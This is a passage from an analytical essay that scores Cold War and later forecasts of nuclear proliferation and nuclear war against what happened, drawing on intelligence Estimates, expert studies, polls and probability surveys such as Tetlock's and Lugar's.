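| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Will probably try unless outsiders deter it | Weapon in 1966 or 1967 |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Cannot do it alone within a decade | Never |
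| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Peaceful work only for the next few years | Never |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Uncertain | Never |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Unlikely while Nehru is prime minister | Test in 1974, weapon in 1988 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Unlikely within a decade | Never |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Highly unlikely | Never |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Unlikely | Never |
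| Australia | Unclear | Low | Not among the candidates | Never |
| South Africa | Not in the table | Not in the table | Not among the candidates | Weapon in 1979 |

Among the unarmed countries that could test within ten years, McNamara rated only China's and Israel's motivation above "moderate", and those were the two that armed themselves. His list of eight looks odd beside the table. It includes Australia, whose motivation he rated low, and South Africa, which he did not rate, but leaves out Canada, which could have tested sooner than anyone but China. Burr and Montford add that McNamara doubted whether every country able to build the bomb would do so within the decade, given the expense and the likely international pressure. Kennedy did not mention any of this to his audience.

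The agencies gave the same lead times as McNamara for the seven countries other than China that appear in both documents, so the two forecasts were not independent. They also explained that the lead times started from a decision to test a device. Sweden could test one two or three years after deciding to, and it had not decided. These were conditional forecasts, and most of the countries never made that decision.

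### What the intelligence agencies expected

Three months after Kennedy's news conference, the agencies told the government in secret that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years". They thought eight countries could afford to build a bomb and a means of delivering it in that time, since a minimal programme would cost only $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. But they believed only China had started, and that Israel would probably try. Those two and the existing four would make six nuclear states in 1973, which was the actual number.

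That is the best forecast of the number of nuclear states in the Cold War record, but for decades few people could read it in full. The CIA at first withheld the discussion of the candidates. By 2005, when the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, a guide to the declassified texts, the CIA had released all of that discussion except the part on Israel. It released more in 2026. In 2004 Lavoy, working from a copy with the names removed, presumed that the eight candidates were McNamara's eight, and Yusuf wrote that the agencies had repeated McNamara's forecast. In fact the agencies listed Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa, and their conclusion was much less alarming than his.

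The analysts thought it unlikely that any country would stockpile bombs of its own design without testing them, except under very unusual pressure, but Israel apparently did. They also hedged, warning that the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if the restraints on the other candidates gave way, and that a country such as Indonesia might decide to develop nuclear weapons. Still, they made definite forecasts for most of the countries that mattered, and over their ten-year horizon nearly all of those forecasts were right.

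The National Security Archive's guide begins with the Estimate of June 1957, in which analysts were nearly certain that more countries would get the bomb over the next decade. The guide calls this forecast pessimistic, but it was correct. There were three nuclear states in June 1957 and six ten years later.

They were worse at predicting which countries these would be. They thought Canada, France and Sweden could each produce weapons within a decade from their own resources, and they gave Japan about an even chance of a bomb. They put China and Israel among the countries furthest away, believing that each would need major foreign help to get even one weapon in ten years. Both got foreign help, China from the Soviet Union and Israel from France, so this judgment was not exactly wrong, but it gave readers little reason to watch the two countries that would follow France. The State Department's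 intelligence bureau did no better. According to the Wilson Center, in May 1957 it expected French, Swedish and West German weapons within ten years and was right only about France.

By September 1960 the agencies were more careful. They thought that China had almost certainly begun a weapons programme and could test a device between 1962 and 1964, which it did. Yusuf reports that they expected Sweden to need seven or eight years to get the bomb and West Germany six to eight. The National Security Archive adds that they considered both unlikely to go ahead unless circumstances changed. The CIA has redacted the passages on Israel, but the remaining text implies about five nuclear states at the end of 1964, which was the correct number. A month later Kennedy told a television audience to expect at least ten nuclear states.

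China's test made the agencies more nervous about its neighbours. In an Estimate finished days later, in October 1964, they gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within the next few years. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* credits them in its title with predicting the bomb. That is generous, because India did not test for another ten years and did not have a weapon for more than twenty. The agencies correctly put the odds against a Japanese bomb and called a West German one unlikely.

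The forecasters also changed their minds about Israel. In 1963 they had expected it to try for a bomb, but in December 1964 the CIA told a presidential panel that Israel had "probably decided to not build nuclear weapons". Israel had a bomb within about two and a half years.

The Estimate of January 1966 corrected this. A fuller release of it, which the National Security Archive describes, shows that the agencies named two serious contenders, India and Israel. They believed that Israel had stockpiled enough uranium for a few weapons but had not yet built any. They thought Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa were the countries most likely to want the bomb over the next decade, and that all three would need substantial outside help. Lavoy and Yusuf both report that the agencies expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years, but Lavoy was reading a censored copy and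 Yusuf relied on him.

Four of those five countries eventually built nuclear weapons, and the fifth, Egypt, gave up its efforts after losing the 1967 war with Israel. The analysts also discussed Australia, Indonesia, Switzerland and Taiwan, none of which built one. They underestimated South Africa, which in Lavoy's account produced six bombs that aircraft could carry. Their timing was also imprecise. By January 1976, ten years later, only Israel among the five had a weapon, although India had exploded its device.

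Forecasts grew more pessimistic after that explosion. In December 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan. South Africa had the bomb four years later and Pakistan twelve years later. The other eight have never had it, though Iran is still a threshold state. The CIA set no deadline, so the forecast was poor but not refuted. But the CIA also wrote that there was "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and that the realistic aim was to delay and space out the emergence of new nuclear states. Four states have acquired nuclear weapons in the 51 years since, counting India, which built its weapons later.

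### What outside experts expected

The National Planning Association, a private American research body, published the most systematic early study in 1960. The study used measures of industry and technology to judge which countries could make nuclear explosives. According to Yusuf, it sorted countries into three groups: twelve that could produce two to four plutonium bombs within five years, eight that lacked the technical manpower, and six that had the technical capacity but not the money.

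Of the first twelve, France had already tested a bomb in February 1960, China followed in 1964, and India did so much later. The other nine (Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany) never did. This doesn't strictly refute the study, which claimed that these countries *could* build a bomb, and most of them probably could have. But it was a poor guide to which countries would. Israel, the next to get the bomb after China, was not among the 26 countries named across the study's three groups.

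The study's numbers resemble Kennedy's. The twelve countries in its first group plus the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain make 15, and adding the second group makes 23. Nothing in the debate shows that he used the study, but anyone who read such a count of capable countries as a forecast of nuclear states would have reached similar figures.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated when each of ten countries could build a bomb and separately described its mood about having one. They thought the mood favoured nuclear weapons only in China and West Germany, and noted that West Germany was looking for an arrangement with its allies. They correctly dated China's capability to between 1963 and 1965. They also predicted that Canada, India, Israel and Sweden would continue to hold back, which was right for Canada and Sweden,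 and for India for another decade or more. Their one clear error about the 1960s was Israel, which they thought could not have a bomb before 1968 but which had one by 1967 at the latest.

Four years later Beaton was no longer optimistic. In *Must the Bomb Spread?* (1966), he suggested that eight more states could get nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985: Canada, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. He thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf lists the 16 countries, from Argentina to Yugoslavia, that Beaton thought might join between 1985 and 1995. The two groups add up to 24, so the total of 32 must include eight states armed before 1975. Those would be the five nuclear states of the time and three more, presumably India, Israel and Japan.

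On that reading, Beaton's scenario had eight nuclear states by 1975, 16 by 1985 and 32 by 1995. The true figures were six, seven and eight. Of the eight states he added between 1975 and 1985, only South Africa got the bomb on schedule, and Pakistan was two years late. None of the 16 he added for 1995 had it by then, and three of them, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Yugoslavia, had broken up or disappeared. Beaton was describing what might happen, and he allowed that arms control agreements could change it. Still, his figure for 1995 was four times the true one, and only his figure for 1975 came close.

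After India's test, many writers stopped counting countries one by one and began to forecast chains, in which each new bomb would push a rival to build its own. In 1977 the American analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt set out five such chains involving 22 countries. One ran from India to Pakistan, Iran and the Arab states, and another included Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Pakistan did follow India in building a bomb, but no other country in that chain did. South Africa, which was in none of the five chains, had a bomb within two years.

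Forecasts about Japan changed quickly. In the mid-1970s, several commentators were certain it would get the bomb unless the United States strengthened its promise of protection. Yusuf finds that by the early 1980s most thought Japan would probably not get the bomb, although nobody expected the superpowers to do much more for its security.

### Right countries, wrong dates?

Yusuf also draws a more favourable conclusion. He writes that every country that eventually built nuclear weapons was on the lists of suspects, and that the forecasters' mistakes were mostly about timing. The lists only partly support this conclusion.

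| List | Countries named | Had a weapon by the deadline | Ever had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960, first group | 12 | 2 by 1965 | 3 |
| The same study, all three groups | 26 | No single deadline | 4 |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | 10 | 2 by 1971 | 3 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 | 2 by 1973 | 4 |
| CIA, June 1963, able to build | 8 | 2 by 1973 | 3 |
| The same Estimate, expected to try | 2 | 2 by 1973 | 2 |
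| Estimate of 1966, the five leading suspects | 5 | 1 by 1976 | 4 |
| Beaton, 1966, first eight | 8 | 1 by 1985 | 2 |
| Beaton, 1966, all 24 | 24 | 2 by 1995 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | No deadline | 2 |
| Dunn and Overholt, 1977 | 22 | No deadline | 3, including Israel, which already had one |

A long list is almost certain to include a few of the right countries, so their inclusion is a weak test of a forecast. Even the longest lists missed some, such as Israel and South Africa. North Korea is on none of these lists, so Yusuf's conclusion applies to it only if later lists are counted. The short lists did best because they were based on which countries wanted the bomb as well as which could build it.

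Yusuf's broader finding that most forecasters expected too much proliferation holds up well. In every row with a deadline, except for the two countries named in June 1963, most of the countries were still unarmed at the deadline. His claim that outside experts were worse than the agencies is true on the whole but needs qualifying. It rests largely on the contrast between the calm secret Estimates of the early 1960s and studies such as the National Planning Association's, which measured capability but not intent. Beaton and Maddox, who were outsiders, did about as well as the agencies in 1962, and the CIA's list of 1975 was no better than most outside work. Yusuf himself notes that the agencies seemed as gloomy as everyone else after 1964, though this is much truer of 1975 than of 1966.

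His survey relies on declassified American documents and on writing in English, including some by Australian, British, Canadian, French, German and Indian experts, and it leaves out Soviet and Chinese commentators. He calls it brief, and it discusses selected examples from what he says are dozens, if not hundreds, of projections, so although it is good evidence of the direction of the errors, it cannot give their average size. Because he took the 1966 Estimate from Lavoy's account, he also missed its judgment about Israel, which was one of the agencies' best.

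### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters also sometimes underestimated how soon a country would get the bomb. American analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come about four years later than it did, even though they had more reason to watch the Soviet Union than any other country. Their earliest estimate, from 1946, had been a little closer, with a range of 1950 to 1953.

The agencies did better on the date of China's first test, but by luck, because their reasoning was wrong. They knew of a small reactor in China that they thought could make plutonium. In June 1963 the CIA and its partners estimated from the reactor's probable starting date that a first test could come in early 1964 but was more likely late that year or afterwards. China tested its bomb in October 1964, but the bomb contained highly enriched uranium, which is made by a different process in a different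 kind of plant. Yusuf reports that all the intelligence forecasts had predicted a plutonium device, and that in July 1963 the CIA thought China would have no enriched uranium ready before 1966 and more probably not until 1968 or 1969.

Forecasts about India were wrong in both directions. In 1964 the agencies expected it to decide to build a bomb within a few years, but it didn't test one until 1974. Almost nobody predicted that it would test again in 1998 and declare itself a nuclear state.

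## What panels and surveys of experts expected

The best-known nuclear forecasts came from individuals, whom people may remember because they were unusually gloomy. Panels and surveys are a fairer sample of expert opinion because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers, though the sample still isn't random. Most experts polled this way were less pessimistic about war than Snow or Morgenthau. On proliferation, experts surveyed in 1980 made much the same mistake as everyone else, but experts who had to give a probability for each country did well.

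### Four groups without numbers

The most pessimistic panel met in December 1974. Five members of a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control told an audience of about 80 that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned the arms race and promoted non-proliferation worldwide. The five included Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on the strategy of conflict, and George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Harvard's student newspaper reported the discussion in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War* (Burns, 1974).

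The 25 years ended in 1999 without a nuclear war, and the panel's condition only partly excuses its forecast. The superpowers were already promoting non-proliferation through the treaty of 1970, but the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, so the danger the panel described lasted for at least 12 of the 25 years. If "likely" meant a 70% chance of war over the 25 years, with a constant annual risk of 4.7%, the chance of getting through the first 12 years without one would be 56%. The peace of those years is therefore only weak evidence that the panel exaggerated.

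Schelling and Rathjens also took part in a Harvard Magazine symposium with three scientists, Paul Doty, Richard Garwin and George Kistiakowsky. According to Time magazine's summary, the five judged, without attaching any conditions, that some nuclear wars were likely before the end of the century. In that form the forecast failed, and if "likely" is read as 70%, its Brier score is 0.49.

In 1978 Pugwash, an international organisation concerned with the dangers of nuclear weapons, hosted about 30 experts from ten countries in Toronto to assess the chances of nuclear war by 2000. The experts quoted in a Reuter report on the meeting did not agree that the chances were high, although a New Zealand newspaper ran it under the headline *Experts agree chances are high of nuclear war* (The Press, 1978). Georgy Arbatov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said that the risks were "very great", and that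 without serious arms control the world could soon be in "a very difficult situation". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, said that there was "a small chance" of nuclear war, and that this made it a very big problem.

Arbatov's forecast can't be scored, because its condition was loose and it predicted a difficult situation rather than a war. Bundy's forecast did well, scoring 0.01 if "small" meant 10%. The two men may not have disagreed much, since a 10% chance of nuclear war is a very great risk by most standards.

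By 1985 Soviet-American relations had worsened, but a group of security experts inside and outside the US government thought the likelihood of direct conflict between the superpowers was "not much greater" than for most of the previous 40 years, and much lower than in the worst crises. In their consensus report for Georgetown University's Centre for Strategic and International Studies, they also judged the probability of nuclear war in Europe to be low, but warned against assuming that deterrence was inherently stable, according to NZPA-Reuter's *War risk not high, says report*.

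Events were consistent with this group's view, but it made no forecast that can be scored. Saying that a risk has hardly changed doesn't indicate its size, which might have been 0.1% a year or 5%. The experts also warned against expecting any of several developments, including the internal collapse of the Soviet Union, to solve the nuclear problem once and for all. The Soviet Union collapsed six years later, and they were right that this would not solve the problem.

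### The eight countries in the *Next* survey

In 1980 the American magazine *Next* polled 32 specialists in nuclear arms and military affairs. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice, normally seeing the group's answers between rounds. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the experts thought nuclear war within five years was unlikely but that the danger would grow in the second half of the decade. They expected the first nuclear war to be between Israel and the Arab countries, and considered a war between the superpowers almost two and a half times less likely.

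These forecasts can't be scored properly. No war came within five years, which fits a small probability, but JTA reported no figure for it. The ratio of 2.5 to 1 can't be tested because neither war happened.

The experts also expected eight named states to have nuclear weapons within ten years, and that forecast can be checked.

| State | Position in October 1990 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Armed since 1966 or 1967 | Right, but old news |
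| South Africa | Armed since 1979, or 1982 by some accounts | Right, though it may already have had a weapon |
| Pakistan | Armed since 1987 | Right |
| Iraq | Still trying; the Gulf War of 1991 ended its efforts | Wrong |
| South Korea | No weapon, then or since | Wrong |
| Taiwan | No weapon, then or since | Wrong |
| Argentina | No weapon, then or since | Wrong |
| Brazil | No weapon, then or since | Wrong |

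Three of the eight countries count as hits, but only Pakistan was clearly a successful forecast. If the experts had given each country a 70% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The experts also thought that nuclear war could become twice as likely in the 1990s, because more than twice as many nations would have the bomb. That fits a total of 14 nuclear states, if they started from six (the first five and India) and added the eight they named. In 1990 there were nine. Six of the eight countries they named had been on the CIA's 1975 list, so the survey was hardly an independent check on the government's existing fears.

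### Experts who gave probabilities

Few surveys from the 1980s asked experts for numbers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the only one that anyone seems to have scored. In 1988 he asked only 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation, about 21 candidates to acquire nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare that it had them, and back this up with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he repeated the exercise with 34 people, 11 of them specialists, and also asked about nuclear war, which he had not done in 1988.

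*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) published the results only after the last 25-year deadline had passed. The three countries that had met the definition were India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006. The table shows the 25-year forecasts from both rounds together.

| 25-year forecasts | Specialists | Generalists |
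|---|---|---|
| Average probability for states that declared and tested | 72% | 52% |
| Average probability for the rest | 9% | 13% |
| Average Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Always predicting no change would have scored 0.12. Both groups still expected too much proliferation over 25 years, but only by about one nuclear state on a list of 21 candidates. Over all three periods, 23% of the specialists' forecasts that put the chance above 50% were false alarms, compared with 45% of the generalists'.

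One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but "powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. The specialist thought North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later.

These results don't show that experts in the 1980s could foresee which countries would get the bomb, because Tetlock and colleagues pool the two rounds and most of the answers come from 1997. The task was also easier than it looks. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Pakistan already had a weapon in 1988 and India got one that year, so forecasters only had to predict a test and a declaration for those two. North Korea was the only real newcomer. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, attributes the high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

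In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot. The specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, 11% for 25 years, 29% for 50 and 40% for 100. The generalists gave higher averages for ten years (13%) and 25 years (18%), but almost the same figures for 50 and 100.

The specialists have scored better so far, but only because they gave lower probabilities and no nuclear weapon was used. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had been used between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on average over the two periods, and the generalists a slightly better 0.73 (lower is better).

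On average, the specialists expected the 25 years after 2022, four of which have now passed, to be nearly twice as dangerous as the 25 years before. They put the chance of nuclear use at 11% by 2022 and 29% by 2047, which implies a chance of about 20% between those years if there had been none by 2022.

### The public, and the effect of wording

Ordinary Americans often expected war too. Pollsters asked them about it about 200 times between 1944 and the late 1970s, usually by asking whether they expected another world war within a given period. Mueller (1979) gathered the answers in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*. In polls taken between 1947 and 1963, an average of 15% of people expected a world war within six months, 39% within five years and 62% within ten. Most also thought a world war would be nuclear.

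The ten-year figure is inflated because pollsters often asked that question during the Korean War, when fear was highest. One survey was under way in November 1950 when Chinese troops entered the war in force. Among people interviewed up to 27 November, 37% expected a world war within two years, compared with 58% of those interviewed in the following days.

How a question was worded mattered just as much. In the mid-1940s the Roper poll asked whether there would probably be another big war in the next 25 to 30 years, or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected a war than when pollsters asked the standard question about the next ten years. In 1959 Gallup gave people a list of things that might happen in the next 20 years, including an atomic war between Russia and America. The share who chose atomic war was smaller than the share who expected a world war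 within five years in the usual polls.

A 1976 poll tested the effect of wording by asking half the sample whether they expected a "war" in the next ten years and the other half whether they expected a "world war". In the first group 57% said yes, compared with 43% in the second. Mueller concluded that the polls can show whether fear was rising or falling, but not how many people really believed war was coming.

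Even a well-worded question of this kind measures how many people expect a war, not how likely they think it is. If 62% of people expect a war, each of them may think it only slightly more likely than not. The same is true of The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll* (1981), in which 39% of 182 undergraduates expected a nuclear war in their lifetime. Most of those expected it within 25 years, so about 35% of the whole sample were wrong by 2006, though the other 4% or so may still be right.

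A few studies asked people for odds. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of public opinion and found that the average person thought a nuclear war within ten years was fairly unlikely. But people in a 1983 Pittsburgh sample put the chance of one in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in a Chicago sample put it at one in two. Someone who was 40 then would now be 83, so the period these lifetime forecasts cover is nearly over. With no nuclear war so far, their Brier scores are about 0.11 and 0.25.

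The Pittsburgh figure is close to the 29% that Tetlock's specialists gave for 50 years. Education also made little difference to expectations over long periods. In the Cold War polls, 26% of people with a college education expected a world war within five years, compared with 42% of those who had left after grade school, but the two groups hardly differed on whether one would come in their lifetime.

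### Surveys since the Cold War

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within five and ten years. For the ten-year period, the average answer was 29% and the median was 20%. A few very high answers, including four of 100%, raised the average. Most experts (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

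No nuclear attack came by 2015, so the median forecast scores 0.04, the average forecast scores 0.085, and the four respondents who were certain of an attack score 1. Lugar also asked about other kinds of terrorism. The median was 20% for a major biological attack within ten years and 40% for a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, affecting a large part of a city. Neither happened. Even if all three medians were right and the events were independent, there was a 38% chance that none of them would happen, so these misses are weak evidence against the forecasts.

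The same experts did much worse on proliferation. Lugar asked how many more countries would get a working nuclear weapon. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within 20. All three deadlines have passed, and only North Korea got one in that time, or no country did if North Korea already had a working weapon when it declared itself a nuclear state in February 2005. Of the 63 people who answered the 20-year question, only three expected fewer than two new nuclear states. In December 2009, as the five-year deadline approached, one respondent called the findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

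Lugar wrote that he did not mean the survey to be a scientific poll, but many people used it as one. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected later references to the survey and found that journalists generally quoted the average of 29% rather than the median of 20%. A 2005 academic paper described the result as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world.

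Later surveys have asked about much larger disasters. In 2015 the think tank Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled 50 national security experts. Overall they gave a 6.8% chance of a nuclear war that would kill more people than the Second World War, which killed roughly 80 million. PS21's announcement gives the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, so the deadline is either 2035 or 2040. A follow-up article, *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (PS21, 2015), gives it as 20 years.

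Parts of the 2015 poll can already be scored. The experts gave a 40% chance of conflict between India and Pakistan within 20 years, and a 27% chance of conflict between Iran and the United States, Israel or the Gulf states. Both conflicts have happened, the first in May 2025, so the experts weren't too pessimistic about conventional war. They also gave a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and a 6% chance of nuclear use in a war with Iran, which implies that about one in five such wars would go nuclear. Neither conflict has done so so far.

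The largest survey is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants typically spent nine hours on it, and estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%.

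The surveys covered different periods, so the table gives the constant annual risk that each answer implies. The scores are for the group's figure.

| Who | Event | Probability | Annual hazard | Deadline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1997 | Any use in combat | 5% in 10 years | 0.5% | 2007 | 0.0025 |
| Specialists, 1997 | Any use in combat | 11% in 25 years | 0.5% | 2022 | 0.012 |
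| Specialists, 1997 | Any use in combat | 29% in 50 years | 0.7% | 2047 | Too early |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Any nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% | 2015 | 0.04 |
| Security experts, 2015 | Over 80 million deaths | 6.8% in 20 or 25 years | 0.3% to 0.4% | 2035 or 2040 | Too early |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% | 2045 | Too early |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% | 2045 | Too early |

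Lugar's experts put the annual chance of a nuclear attack about four times as high as Tetlock's specialists had put the chance of nuclear use eight years earlier. Fear of terrorism after September 2001 probably explains much of the gap, though Lugar also chose different people and worded the question differently. All the annual figures are far below the 26% that Snow's deadline implied.

In the 2024 survey's shorter-range forecasts, the median expert gave a 25% chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2030 and a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by then. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. According to Williams and colleagues, the median was 1% among 12 experts and 0.5% among 88 superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the superforecasters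 in that tournament expected more proliferation but less nuclear conflict than the experts did. If no such war happens by 2030, the two medians will score 0.0001 and 0.000025, so it will be hard to tell which group was better.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters and specialists. They described imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one stage to the next, from 100 more deaths up to the use of nuclear weapons against an American state. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) reported extraordinary disagreement among the participants in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*. Nobody can score these estimates, because they are conditional on imaginary crises.

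The disagreement extends to real cases. Kwong and colleagues cite eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. An average of such numbers depends almost entirely on the highest one or two.

Governments also use conditional estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew across the river that November before they could be encircled, so the estimate can't be scored.

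## Why the forecasts ran high, and whether the quoted ones are typical

Most forecasts of the number of nuclear states were too high, and so were the best-known forecasts of nuclear war. A forecast is alarmist only if it was higher than the evidence available at the time supported, though critics often call anyone who made these forecasts an alarmist. Someone who gave a 30% chance of nuclear use in the 1960s may have weighed the evidence well, even though no nuclear weapon was used. An alarmist can also be right by luck. If one bomb had exploded by accident in 1969, Snow's forecast would have come true, but he would still have had no grounds in 1960 for calling it certain.

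Applying this definition requires some idea of what a sensible person could have concluded at the time. For the number of nuclear states, one can make a crude estimate by assuming that new ones would keep appearing at the same rate as before. By October 1960, three states had followed the United States in 15 years, or one every five years.

| Forecast | Total forecast | Total if the past rate continued | Actual total |
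|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Beaton in 1966, for 1995 | 32 | 10 or 11 | 8 |

A good forecasting rule is easy to pick in hindsight, and forecasters had reasons to expect the pace to quicken. McNamara, for instance, thought bombs could become much cheaper. So it was reasonable to forecast somewhat more than the old rate. But Kennedy's lowest figure in 1960 was alarmist, because it required six new nuclear states in about four years, roughly seven times the past rate, and his only evidence was some inventions he didn't name. His figures from 1963 and Beaton's from 1966 were also alarmist if they were best guesses, but both men were describing what might happen.

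Forecasts of war are harder to judge because there was no past rate to extend. Snow's forecast is an exception because his deadline implied a risk of about 26% a year. If the risk had been that high since the first Soviet bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching December 1960 without a nuclear explosion would have been less than 4%. Snow could have replied that the danger was growing with the arsenals, but that would have justified concern rather than certainty. Those 11 years were hardly evidence against an estimate of 2% a year.

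### Ability and intention

The most common mistake in forecasting proliferation was to assume that a country able to build a bomb would want one. Canada is the clearest example. Several lists included it because it could have built a bomb quickly, but it never tried. Listing Sweden was more forgivable, because Sweden did military nuclear research before deciding against a weapon.

The French political scientist Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that this mistake is part of a "proliferation paradigm", the view, shared by American experts and officials since the 1960s, that the number of nuclear states naturally rises and policy can only slow the increase. He replies that most states have never tried to get nuclear weapons. Even the most pessimistic count he found has 39 states engaging in nuclear activity of any kind, about a fifth of the members of the United Nations.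 By his count, 28 states gave up their nuclear ambitions and only ten built a weapon.

One of his arguments is weaker. More states ended their nuclear activities after getting a research reactor than before, and he infers that a reactor doesn't make a bomb more likely. To show that, he would have to compare how often states with reactors went on to build a bomb with how often states without them did. Ability matters, since a state can't build a bomb without it, but the forecasters were wrong to think it was enough.

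In the secret Estimate of June 1963, the intelligence agencies would have predicted six nuclear states too many for 1973 if they had counted every country that could afford a bomb, without asking which of them wanted one.

Forecasters had an understandable reason to look only at ability. An analyst can count reactors and engineers, but a government's intentions are hard to observe and may change with the next prime minister. Even people who knew the record of past forecasts focused on ability. Tucker (1988), in *The Nuclear Future*, a paper for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reviewed four decades of nuclear prophecies and advised "considerable skepticism" about new ones. Two pages later he wrote that some 30 countries could now build nuclear weapons and that some of them were "bound to do so". Since then only India, which got its weapon that year, and North Korea have done so, which makes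 "some" true but is a small share of the 30.

Japan is the country that forecasters have most often expected to change its mind about nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, said that the Japanese were "heading towards becoming a nuclear power in five years". *Japan Is Destined to Have Nuclear Weapons*, in The National Interest, opens with this remark. The forecast runs to April 2028, so it could still prove right. In *East Asia's Nuclear Drift*, Akiyama (2026) thinks the political foundations of the region's nuclear order are eroding as American guarantees come under strain, though East Asia is not necessarily on the verge of a wave of proliferation.

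### Chains and trends

Forecasters also expected each country that got the bomb to lead several others to build their own. Pelopidas tests this idea on Egypt, which began a weapons programme in the 1950s, when it was militarily stronger than Israel and knew little about Israel's nuclear work. By the early 1970s Egypt had lost a war to Israel, knew more about the Israeli programme, and had no Soviet nuclear guarantee that its president would admit to. If the forecasters' idea were right, Egypt should have been trying harder than ever to build a bomb, but it had given up the effort.

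This is a good case against the idea that states respond automatically, but it isn't conclusive. Pelopidas says that Egypt's resources in the 1960s at least matched those of Israel or Pakistan when they started. But American analysts in 1963 thought Egypt could not build a bomb by itself within a decade. If they were right, Egypt may have stopped partly because it was failing. When China armed itself, Japan could have built a bomb but had an American guarantee. So neither country shows what a state would have done if it could build a bomb and had no such guarantee.

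Nuclear weapons did sometimes spread in chains, as China's bomb helped push India towards its own and India's 1974 test did the same to Pakistan. But a chain reaction grows only if each event sets off more than one other on average. China and India each prompted about one country to follow, and no country has built a bomb in response to Pakistan's. Dunn and Overholt's 1977 chains, which involved 22 countries, required much more branching.

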